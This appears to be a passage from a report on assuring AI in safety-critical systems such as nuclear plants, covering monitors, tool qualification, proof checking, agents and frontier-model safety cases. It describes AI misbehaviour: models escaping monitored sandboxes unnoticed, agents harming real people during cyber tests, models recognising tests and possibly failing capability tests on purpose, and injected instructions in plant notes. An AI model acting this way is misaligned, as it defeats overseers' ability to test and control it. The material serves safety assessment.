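A negative covariance is also possible, and designers should aim for one. Suppose the monitor misses only 0.01% of the hard demands and 0.101% of the others. It still misses about 0.1% on average, but both channels now fail together on only about 1 demand in 500,000, one-fifth of the rate expected under independence. A monitor that uses a different physical principle from the other channel is most likely to achieve this. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) reports that experiments have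 repeatedly shown that designers cannot assume independence, although diversity can still bring large benefits on average.

Testers can check for this problem by testing the monitor on demands that the learned channel fails. In the table's example, the monitor misses 0.1% of all demands but 4.5% of those on which the learned channel fails. Testing it on 100 such failures would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one miss, and collecting them would take about 10,000 realistic demands. A test set with too few hard demands would hide the weakness.

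If nobody can estimate the covariance, the assessor can give the learned channel no credit. The assessor then uses the monitor's pfd, 0.001 in this example, as the system's, because the two channels cannot fail together more often than the monitor fails. This is close to the suggestion from the first UK sandbox that safety analysis should assume the AI always fails.

### A monitor that may be perfect

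A very simple monitor allows a stronger argument. Littlewood and Rushby consider a monitor that may be perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that would ever make it fail in a critical way. They prove that

system pfd ≤ p_A × p_np

where p_A is the pfd of the complex channel and p_np is the probability that the monitor is not perfect. If the learned channel fails on 1% of demands and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.0001.

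This result holds even when some demands are hard. A perfect monitor catches every failure, and the bound for an imperfect monitor already assumes the worst case, in which it misses every failure of the other channel.

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England prompted this work. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The system's required probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it is probably perfect might have been plausible.

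The formula treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and an assessor who doubts one channel may also doubt the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue to work on this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. The formula also leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately.

A monitor with perfect logic can still receive bad data. Littlewood and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and that software had no diverse backup. The rover has a similar weakness. Its network and monitor run in isolated parts of the computer, but both use the same three distances from one laser scanner. The software discards everything above the rover's height of half a metre and reduces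 the rest to three directions. Neither the network nor the monitor would detect an obstacle that does not show up in those three distances.

### Learned detectors as monitors

When nobody can specify a limit for a monitor to check, designers may train a second model to recognise inputs unlike the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. The second model needs the same kind of evidence as the first because it is also a learned component. If both learned from the same data, they may share its gaps, a risk the Idaho study also identified for networks from different suppliers.

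Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. All the methods assume that training and in-service data have the same distribution, and some reduce the main model's accuracy. Adelard also warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and operators would soon have little reason to take them seriously.

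The NRC's pump-fault detector, which did a similar job, gave false alarms until the researchers raised its threshold, and it missed the heat exchanger leak. Such a detector will also raise a false alarm when the network handles an unfamiliar input correctly, and miss a failure on an input that looks ordinary. These detectors can still give operators an extra reason to hand over to the fallback, but there is little basis yet for claiming a probability of failure on demand for them.

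### People as monitors

A human supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, confirm it, and act before it causes harm. In the pressure example, the pressure goes from the inner limit to the outer one in 7.5 seconds if nobody intervenes. That is too short for an operator to diagnose the problem and bring the pressure under control, so conventional equipment has to do this job. A person could more realistically monitor a model that plans next month's maintenance.

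Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses is to have a person approve every decision or only the most important ones, though this may not work where decisions are fast or there is a lot of data. Even with plenty of time, a supervisor is likely to miss a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of obvious errors but only 20% of plausible ones. If 8 in 10 of the model's errors are plausible, the supervisor catches 34% overall. In a training exercise that used only obvious errors, the same supervisor would catch 90%. This is the problem of hard demands again, since the errors that good models still make tend to be mainly in cases that people also find difficult.

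The ASTM standard is not entirely consistent about whether a person counts as an assured function. It allows a person to act as the fallback, which is supposed to be fully assured. But one of its examples is a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, of a kind used on US Air Force F-16s, and it treats the pilot as the unassured function on the grounds that a licence does not fully address the ways human performance can fail. The software lets the pilot fly until a collision is imminent, takes over to avoid the ground, and then hands control back.

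Nagarajan and colleagues describe a more cautious role for the pilot in their example of a machine-learning autopilot. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional fallback responds first, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The pilot adds protection, but the safety claim does not depend on how quickly the pilot notices the problem. Adelard recommends more research into how operators detect AI errors. Until researchers have measured how often operators miss errors in a particular task, a licensee would do better to treat supervision as an additional defence than to claim a reliability figure for it in the safety case.

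## Can a learned model help build safety software without being qualified itself?

A learned model can help write safety software without being qualified if people or trusted tools check everything it produces. This works best for code, because engineers can review and test it, and a proof checker can sometimes confirm that it meets a specification for every input. It works much less well for hazard analyses and safety cases, because no tool can detect a hazard that nobody thought of.

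### How standards grade development tools

A faulty compiler can put an error into a program whose source code is correct. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 therefore sorts development tools into three classes by the harm a tool's error could do. The conventional examples in this table come from *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a set of slides from the certifier UL Solutions. The last column is an inference from the definitions.

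| Class | What a faulty tool could do | Conventional example | Task for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that affects the executable code | Text editor | Tidying meeting notes |
| T2 | Miss a defect, but not create one | Static analysis tool | Writing tests |
| T3 | Put an error into the executable code | Compiler | Writing the code |

For a T3 tool, developers need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. Without it, they need effective measures to control any failures that the tool's faults could cause. No specification states what code a language model will write for a given request, so only the second route is realistic.

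In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard, DO-330, sets out five tool qualification levels. A code generator for level A software must meet the strictest, TQL-1, while a tool that could only miss errors may need just TQL-5.

The nuclear standards follow similar reasoning. IEC 60880 considers a tool's potential to introduce faults and the chance that later steps would reveal them. IEEE 7-4.3.2, which the US regulator endorses, lets developers rely on a tool if their own verification and validation would catch the defects it introduces or misses.

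All these rules leave room to treat a language model much like a human programmer. The standards call for competent staff and require other people to check their work, but nobody certifies that a programmer makes no mistakes.

### Direct and indirect verification

The third edition of IEC 61508 would make the link between checking and qualification more explicit. IEC's February 2025 draft of Part 4 defines direct verification as checking a tool's output without depending on any other software tool. Indirect verification depends on at least one other tool, or takes place after engineers have combined the output with other parts of the system. A person who reads generated code on paper verifies it directly, while test software and proof checkers verify it indirectly. (Strictly, reading the code on a screen also depends on software, but the committee presumably didn't mean to go that far.)

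The draft of Part 3 adds an annex of requirements on confidence in tools. EL-Sayed shows the grades as they stood in November 2024. This table gives the minimum confidence, from 1 to 4, that developers would need in a tool that generates code. The columns grade the tool's impact on functional safety.

| Where users would detect the tool's errors | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
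| In its direct input or output | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| In data derived from its input or output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At confidence level 4, the highly recommended evidence includes the tool's architecture specification and tests of its modules with coverage measurements. Nobody could supply this for a language model in any useful sense. At level 1, only a plan for using the tool and its user documentation are highly recommended. Good checks on the output could therefore make a tool that can't be qualified usable, even for the most serious functions. A proof checker would probably belong in the top row, because it examines the generated code itself.

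### One trip routine, three checks

Suppose engineers ask a language model for a routine that trips the reactor when at least two of four pressure readings exceed 2,385 psi. The model writes 30 lines of code that do this but also adds a filter that nobody asked for. The filter treats any reading more than 100 psi above the average of the last minute as noise and ignores it.

The routine is dangerous, even though it looks like sensible engineering. If the pressure rises steadily from 2,235 to 2,385 psi in 20 seconds, the average over the last minute is still only 2,260 psi. The routine discards all four readings because they are 125 psi above the average, and the reactor does not trip.

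A reviewer would probably notice the filter in 30 lines of code but might approve it as a useful precaution. It would be easier to miss in 30,000 lines.

A test team might set each of the four readings to 2,384, 2,385 or 2,386 psi, which gives 3^4 = 81 combinations. If the team holds each combination steady for a minute before checking the result, the readings match their averages, the filter never acts and all 81 tests pass. A coverage tool would show that the line discarding readings never ran, which should prompt someone to ask what that line is for.

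For a proof, the engineers first write the requirement as a formula:

trip ⇔ (number of readings above 2,385) ≥ 2

The formula has to hold in every cycle, whatever the earlier readings were. The model has to supply both the code and a proof that the code satisfies the formula. With the filter in place, no valid proof exists, because the fast surge is a counterexample.

| Check | Would it expose the filter? | What engineers still have to trust |
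|---|---|---|
| A person reads the code | Probably, if the code is short | The reviewer's skill and attention, the compiler and the hardware |
| A test suite runs the code | Only with a fast surge or a coverage check | The choice of tests, the expected results and the test software |
| A proof checker verifies the code | Yes | The formula, the checker, the compiler and the hardware |

Unlike the other two checks, tests can run the compiled program on the plant's own type of computer, so they may also reveal faults in the compiler or hardware.

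### Proofs too long for anyone to read

IEC's 2024 technical specification on using mathematical proof in safety software, TS 61508-3-2, notes that a proof can be too complex for an assessor to check reliably. Proof checkers largely remove this difficulty, and mathematicians provided an example in November 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and is written in Lean, a language in which a comparatively small program, the kernel, can check each step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

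They did not need to trust Claude or Alpöge, or even follow the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof. As of 22 November, it still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although the Lean proof was complete.

Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checks would not be very independent if the agent's report were the only evidence, but Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat his checks.

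The checkers can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a second checker, nanoda, had a different bug and also accepted it. A third, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nuclear engineers worry about this kind of common-cause failure when they buy "diverse" software.

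Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers add much and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that the second checker nanoda caught all of them. Second checkers therefore seem worth having, but there is no basis for multiplying the checkers' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

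Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy human supervision. An unqualified model thus helped build a tool for checking other models' work. Users still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes, the official kernel that checked the proof, and the compiler that turned con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from the compiler, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

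An AI might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. A safety assessor should still run current versions of the checkers separately from the model.

Evidence for ordinary software is thinner than for mathematics. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes a project in which AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean in about a week. A proof of about 32,000 lines shows that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. But *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic used AI agents to build a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, and that nobody was formally verifying the result.

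### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most readers but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. The post also examines the Lean code that OpenAI released with about 290 AI-generated papers in October 2026. In about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

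The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because experts had already vetted it and it was part of Lean's standard mathematics library. A safety requirement is usually new, and it has to describe physical equipment. The formula for the trip leaves out at least two important things.

The formula does not cover failed transmitters. Many programs represent an invalid reading as "not a number", and any test of whether it exceeds 2,385 comes out false, so a failed transmitter counts as a vote against tripping. If three of the four have failed, the routine cannot trip the reactor, yet the proof remains valid. The engineers would have to add a rule, for example that an invalid reading counts as a vote to trip. The formula also contains no deadline, although the EPR design leaves only 0.9 seconds for sensing and computing.

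The zlib theorem has similar limits. It covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a condition missing from the plain-language requirement. The equation also doesn't require compression, since a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it.

A wrongly stated safety requirement is often just as easy to meet as the right one, so proving that the code meets it may not expose the error. A mistyped setpoint, for example, would make neither the code nor the proof harder to write. Mathematicians have a partial safeguard against such errors, because a wrongly stated theorem is often false and attempts to prove it fail.

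Proof therefore replaces much of the verification work, but people still have to do the validation. This is still a large gain, because reviewers can focus on a page of requirements instead of thousands of lines of code. They can test the requirements against simulated accidents, including failed sensors, before any model writes a routine.

### Tests, hazard analyses and safety cases

If the same model writes the routine and its tests, the same error can affect both. A model that puts the noise filter in the routine might also write a test that passes only if the routine ignores a sudden rise. Engineers can check a test suite by planting faults in the code. If the tests catch 188 of 200 planted faults, the suite detects 94% of faults of those kinds. That result is weak evidence of whether the tests would catch faults that nobody thought to plant, or a mistake in the requirement.

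A hazard analysis has no comparable check. A model's list of hazards may be well written and mostly correct but still dangerously incomplete. The tool classes do not handle this risk well. A requirements tool that generates no code is normally T1, and EL-Sayed points out that the 2010 edition does not require a risk analysis of T1 tools, even if their errors could affect safety. A language model could therefore draft the hazard list without undergoing a risk analysis, although an omission might mean that nobody builds the needed safety function.

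Engineers could make their own list of hazards before looking at the model's. Suppose the model lists 40 hazards, the engineers list 30, and 24 are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. Together the lists contain 46 hazards, so about four are probably missing from both. But obscure hazards are hard for both people and models to find, so the true number is likely to be higher. The method also saves little work, because the engineers still have to do a full analysis.

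Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, which makes automating them tempting. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA study, investigated whether scientific evidence supports using language models to write or assess them. One of its examples was a suggestion in the US aviation regulator's AI roadmap that AI could generate certification documents. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, reports that the study cautioned against using language models to draft this kind of evidence. Parasoft favours the practice if the model is restricted to verifiable sources.

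That restriction would help against invented test reports, but a genuine report may still not support the claim it is cited for. For example, an argument for the trip routine might cite the 81 passed tests as evidence for the false conclusion that the reactor will trip in any surge. Someone has to understand the tests to notice the error, and fluent writing makes it easier to miss.

People write poor safety cases too. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle or despite it. If the struggle is mostly with formatting and cross-referencing, a model can safely take over much of that work. But if engineers discover gaps in a design by struggling to argue that it is safe, having a model draft the argument removes one of the main benefits of a safety case.

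A more defensible use is to have engineers write the case and ask a model to criticise it. Its criticisms may reveal gaps, though checking the useless ones takes some time. The model needs no qualification as long as nobody treats a lack of criticism as evidence that the case is sound.

### AI-written code in bought-in products

A plant operator may rely on AI-written code without choosing to. In its 2026 research for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard expects bought-in products to contain increasing amounts of code written by language models, and is particularly concerned about models that both write and test software. According to de Moura, Google and Microsoft were each reporting by February 2026 that AI generated 25–30% of their new code.

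How much it matters that a model wrote some of the code depends on the evidence for the product. If the operator has the source code and independent specialists analyse it, they can look for the same faults whoever wrote it. If the safety case depends on the supplier's good development practice, the operator needs to know which parts a model wrote and how the supplier checked them.

If a supplier has a model rewrite a product's software, the old operating record counts for little unless the supplier can show why it still applies. This is true even if the product's name and functions stay the same.

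Diversity is also harder to establish. If two suppliers used the same language model, it may have introduced the same mistake into both products, just as vision networks trained on shared images can make the same errors. Operators who rely on diverse suppliers should therefore ask which models those suppliers used, as well as which people and compilers.

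## What do these efforts show about assuring general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose model can meet most of the premises of qualification if engineers freeze it and give it one narrow task. It meets very few when it works as an agent, choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser. Agents also make it less safe to assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in service, a premise safety engineers seldom have to defend. Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who could borrow several criteria from safety engineering, but nobody has decided how much risk those auditors should accept.

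### A language model with one job

This table compares two uses of the same frozen language model. The first, from an earlier example, sorts a chemical plant's alarm messages into five categories. The second is a maintenance agent that reads records, orders parts, reschedules work and emails contractors. The verdicts are inferences from the regulators' practice, not rulings.

| Premise | Alarm sorter | Maintenance agent |
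|---|---|---|
| One specified function | Mostly met: five permitted outputs | Not met: it has a goal and chooses the steps |
| A bounded domain | Met for standard messages, doubtful for free text | Not met, except where permissions restrict it |
| A frozen version | Met if the plant keeps its own copy | Met for the model, but its files and tools change |
| Representative tests | Feasible | Enough tests are feasible, realistic ones are hard |
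| An independent fallback | Met: operators can use the unsorted list | Met only for actions that someone can undo |
| Same behaviour in tests and in service | Met if the tests replay real messages | In doubt |

The sorter's set of possible inputs can be so small that the plant no longer needs the model. If there are 4,000 standard alarm messages, the team can run them all through the model, have engineers check the answers, and install the checked answers as an ordinary lookup table.

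The model is more useful for free text, such as operators' notes, but then nobody can list every possible input. Language models also do not reliably separate data from instructions, so a note that reads "treat everything from pump 3 as routine until Friday" might change how the model sorts other messages in the same batch.

To freeze the sorter, the plant has to fix the model's parameters, the instructions that accompany each message, the software that runs the model, and the setting for how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A plant that rents the model over the internet controls little of this, because the supplier could replace the model overnight. Adelard lists the difference between local and remote AI as a subject that needs research.

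### The same model as an agent

Many different plans could achieve a goal such as "keep the pumps reliable at the lowest cost." Adelard points out that the first steps of a good but unconventional plan can look like a failure. For example, the agent might take a healthy pump out of service to use its bearings in a pump that is about to fail. An operator who saw only the first step would have good reason to stop the agent.

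The agent's domain includes everything its tools can reach. An agent choosing among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences of tools, before counting what it does with each one. Some of those sequences may lead well outside the task. This happened in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that had internet access for a cybersecurity test and, in a small number of runs, took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

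Restricting an agent's permissions is the closest equivalent to a conventional monitor. If the database accepts only "read" requests from the agent's account, the agent cannot alter a maintenance record, whatever it plans. An engineer can write down and check that rule. But an agent that can only read is much less useful, and each added permission reintroduces some risk. Some of the resulting mistakes are harder to undo than others. A manager can cancel an order for the wrong part, but may not be able to recall an email that tells a contractor to open the wrong valve.

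Where permissions are not enough, companies typically have one advanced model monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor is itself a learned model and may share the monitored model's gaps. The monitored model may also change its behaviour depending on what the monitor can see, which is a separate problem from an input that happens to be hard for both.

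AISI tested such monitoring by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result is therefore not a failure rate for normal use, but it suggests that a monitor that worked on last year's model may not work on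 its successor.

### When a model can recognise a test

Conventional software can also behave differently in tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Its engineers had written that behaviour into the code, where a reviewer could in principle have found it, whereas a general-purpose model may acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

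OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting. 凤凰网 reports that the UK study found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. A model that recognises a test may not behave worse outside it, but an assessor who cannot rule that out does not know what the test results mean.

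Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks in service. It recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never fails those. Its failure rate in testing is then

(1 − r) × p

If a model recognises 90% of tests and passes those, but fails on 1% of real tasks, it will fail only 0.1% of the tests. A run of 2,995 successes, which would normally support a failure probability of 0.001, would then support only 0.01. If the model recognises every test, even a very long run of successes is no evidence of how it will perform in service.

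The assessor therefore needs to know *r*, but there is no good way to measure it. Counting how often a model writes "this looks like a test" gives only a minimum, because a model may notice a test without writing that down, and this is becoming more likely. The UK study found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

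The alarm sorter is largely unable to recognise when it is being tested, because its testers can replay recorded messages exactly as the plant produced them. An agent's testers have to simulate a whole workplace, including replies from contractors and records that agree with one another, and any inconsistency may show the agent that it is being tested. Recording what agents do in real work would provide better evidence, but only after people have started to rely on them. Companies can reduce the risk of this early reliance by starting with tasks whose effects are easy to reverse.

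### How safety regulators treat language models

Safety regulators have mostly kept language models out of safety functions. EASA's latest draft would allow them only where criticality is low, and Adelard's advice to ONR puts chat assistants in the first and least risky stage of deployment.

Nuclear plants already use language models for other work. In 2024, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced that it would use Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, to search the plant's technical documents. Adelard suggests that operators might also use a model to summarise plant data.

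These uses can still affect safety. An assistant might quote a valve procedure that the plant replaced last year, and a technician might follow it. Adelard considers it generally impossible to eliminate such plausible errors from language models, so the system around the model has to catch them. The assistant could link to the controlled copy of the procedure, and the plant could require technicians to work from it. Adelard also warns that fluent answers lead people to believe a model understands the plant when it does not. They may then use it for jobs that nobody has assessed.

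Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Adelard questions whether this explains a decision or only makes it easier to trace. The difference matters for a safety case because a model might label an alarm "urgent" and write that pressure was rising, when it had responded to a capitalised word in the message. An assessor could test this by putting the word in lower case without changing the pressure. If the label changes, the written explanation was wrong or incomplete.

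Written reasoning can be useful even if it is not a full explanation, because it sometimes reveals that an agent is planning something it should not do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The later UK findings support the warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

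### What the critics want

Several critics of AI companies come from safety engineering. One is Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argued that developers use safety terms loosely, and proposed assessing AI for a stated use, within an operational design domain, as engineers do for other systems.

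This works well for the alarm sorter but is harder to apply to a chat service with hundreds of millions of users, whose domain is almost anything people might type. Khlaaf could reply that a product nobody can assess should not be on sale. That position is consistent, but it would reject every general-purpose model and so would not help anyone decide which of two models is safer. It also does not address harm that occurs before a product has users, as in AISI's own tests.

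In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, object that AI companies have largely chosen their own thresholds for acceptable risk, while nuclear engineering has long-established ones. The objection is strong, because the companies profit from a lenient threshold and other people bear much of the risk. But it does not show that the nuclear thresholds are right for AI. No known test programme could demonstrate that an agent meets them, so adopting them would amount to a ban. A ban may well be justified for a reactor trip but would be excessive for a tool that drafts emails.

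AI Now's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) applies the criticism to nuclear licensing itself and opposes using language models to speed it up. Its objection is strongest where engineers would otherwise find faults by doing the analysis themselves.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask for more rigour instead of rejecting the companies' approach. They raise three concerns about the companies' safety frameworks: the frameworks draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, give too little detail about which risks are tolerable, and use methods that lack a theory for predicting behaviour beyond the tests. The third concern is the most serious. An engineer who has read the code of a pressure trip knows why it will work at a pressure nobody tested, but nobody has an equivalent understanding of a large language model.

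Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software. Passing 1,000 safety tests supports, at best, a claim of a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a service handling a billion similar requests a day could still fail three million times a day.

These criticisms are not fully independent, since Bloomfield co-founded Adelard and Khlaaf used to work there. Others can check the engineering arguments behind them, but agreement among the three should not count as three separate findings.

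### Safety cases for frontier models

AISI and other researchers have tried to adapt the safety case to frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted even though it could cause one, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

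The inability argument is the most developed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which AISI researchers helped write, provides a template for applying it to cyberattacks. A developer lists ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. The argument suits a general-purpose model because it doesn't require a specified function. But it no longer works once the model can pass the tests, and a model that recognises them might fail deliberately.

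OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

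Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is now examining part of OpenAI's case from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The last column is an inference.

| Claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Tasks that a model could pass by cheating |
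| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A model that recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitors that missed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Hard tasks solved with no written reasoning |

Three of the four claims could fail together. If the fourth is false, the monitors may have missed attempts during internal use, and testers who read the model's reasoning may also have been misled. Only the first claim can rest mainly on different evidence, namely the training tasks and the behaviour they rewarded. A nuclear assessor would treat the other claims' shared dependence on written reasoning as a possible common-cause failure and ask for evidence that does not rely on it.

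The critics and the people adapting safety cases disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend structured assurance cases. They object to the evidence, and OpenAI accepts much of that objection in its concession about rigour.

### Capability thresholds and resilience

Others reply that a component's reliability is the wrong thing to measure. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so the defence has to lie elsewhere, for instance in email filters. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the main aim of AI policy should be resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

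Society's resilience to AI harms serves much the same purpose as a reactor's containment building, which exists because designers assume that other defences may fail. But the designers also have to show that the building would withstand the resulting accident, and few of society's defences against AI have undergone a comparable test. Resilience is a good answer to many small, recoverable harms but a poor one to a single disaster, and it may weaken if the defenders rely on the same models as the attackers.

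Capability thresholds are another alternative. The company decides in advance which safeguards it must add if a model can do something dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use directly.

A threshold can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and described plans for stronger monitoring and security.

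However, thresholds only postpone the reliability question. Below the threshold, the company relies on tests that the model might recognise as tests. Above it, the company has to show that the safeguards work. If a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests and attackers make 100,000 attempts, about 100 will succeed. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one success could do, so the company needs a failure rate for the filter and a judgement about acceptable harm, which is what the safety engineers were asking for. The engineers' methods may also suit the filter better than the model, because a filter has one stated function.

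### What could the accord's auditors check?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but no date is set for the auditors to finish.

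The companies will therefore hire auditors before the standards are due, and each will write its own standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

Auditors could fill some of it with criteria from safety engineering. The accord contains none of these.

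| Criterion | Where it comes from | Can auditors apply it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The report names the model version, its uses and the conditions | Certificates for safety products | Yes |
| The company set its pass marks before testing | Statistical testing | Yes, if it kept dated records |
| The evidence includes failed tests | Nuclear regulators' common position | Yes, with enough access |
| The monitor works on cases where the model misbehaves | Analysis of joint failures | Partly, because realistic cases are scarce |
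| The model cannot tell the tests from real use | The premise that agents threaten | Partly, because there is no agreed measure |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A regulator's decision | No, because nobody has set the level |

The first three could improve audits immediately. An auditor can find that a company lowered a pass mark after seeing the results, even without a theory of neural networks. The first also limits how long a report stays valid. Desai mentions a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting, which would be too infrequent for a company that changes its model every month.

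An evaluator's independence depends partly on who the work is for. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for them to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, protection from retaliation, and the right to publish.

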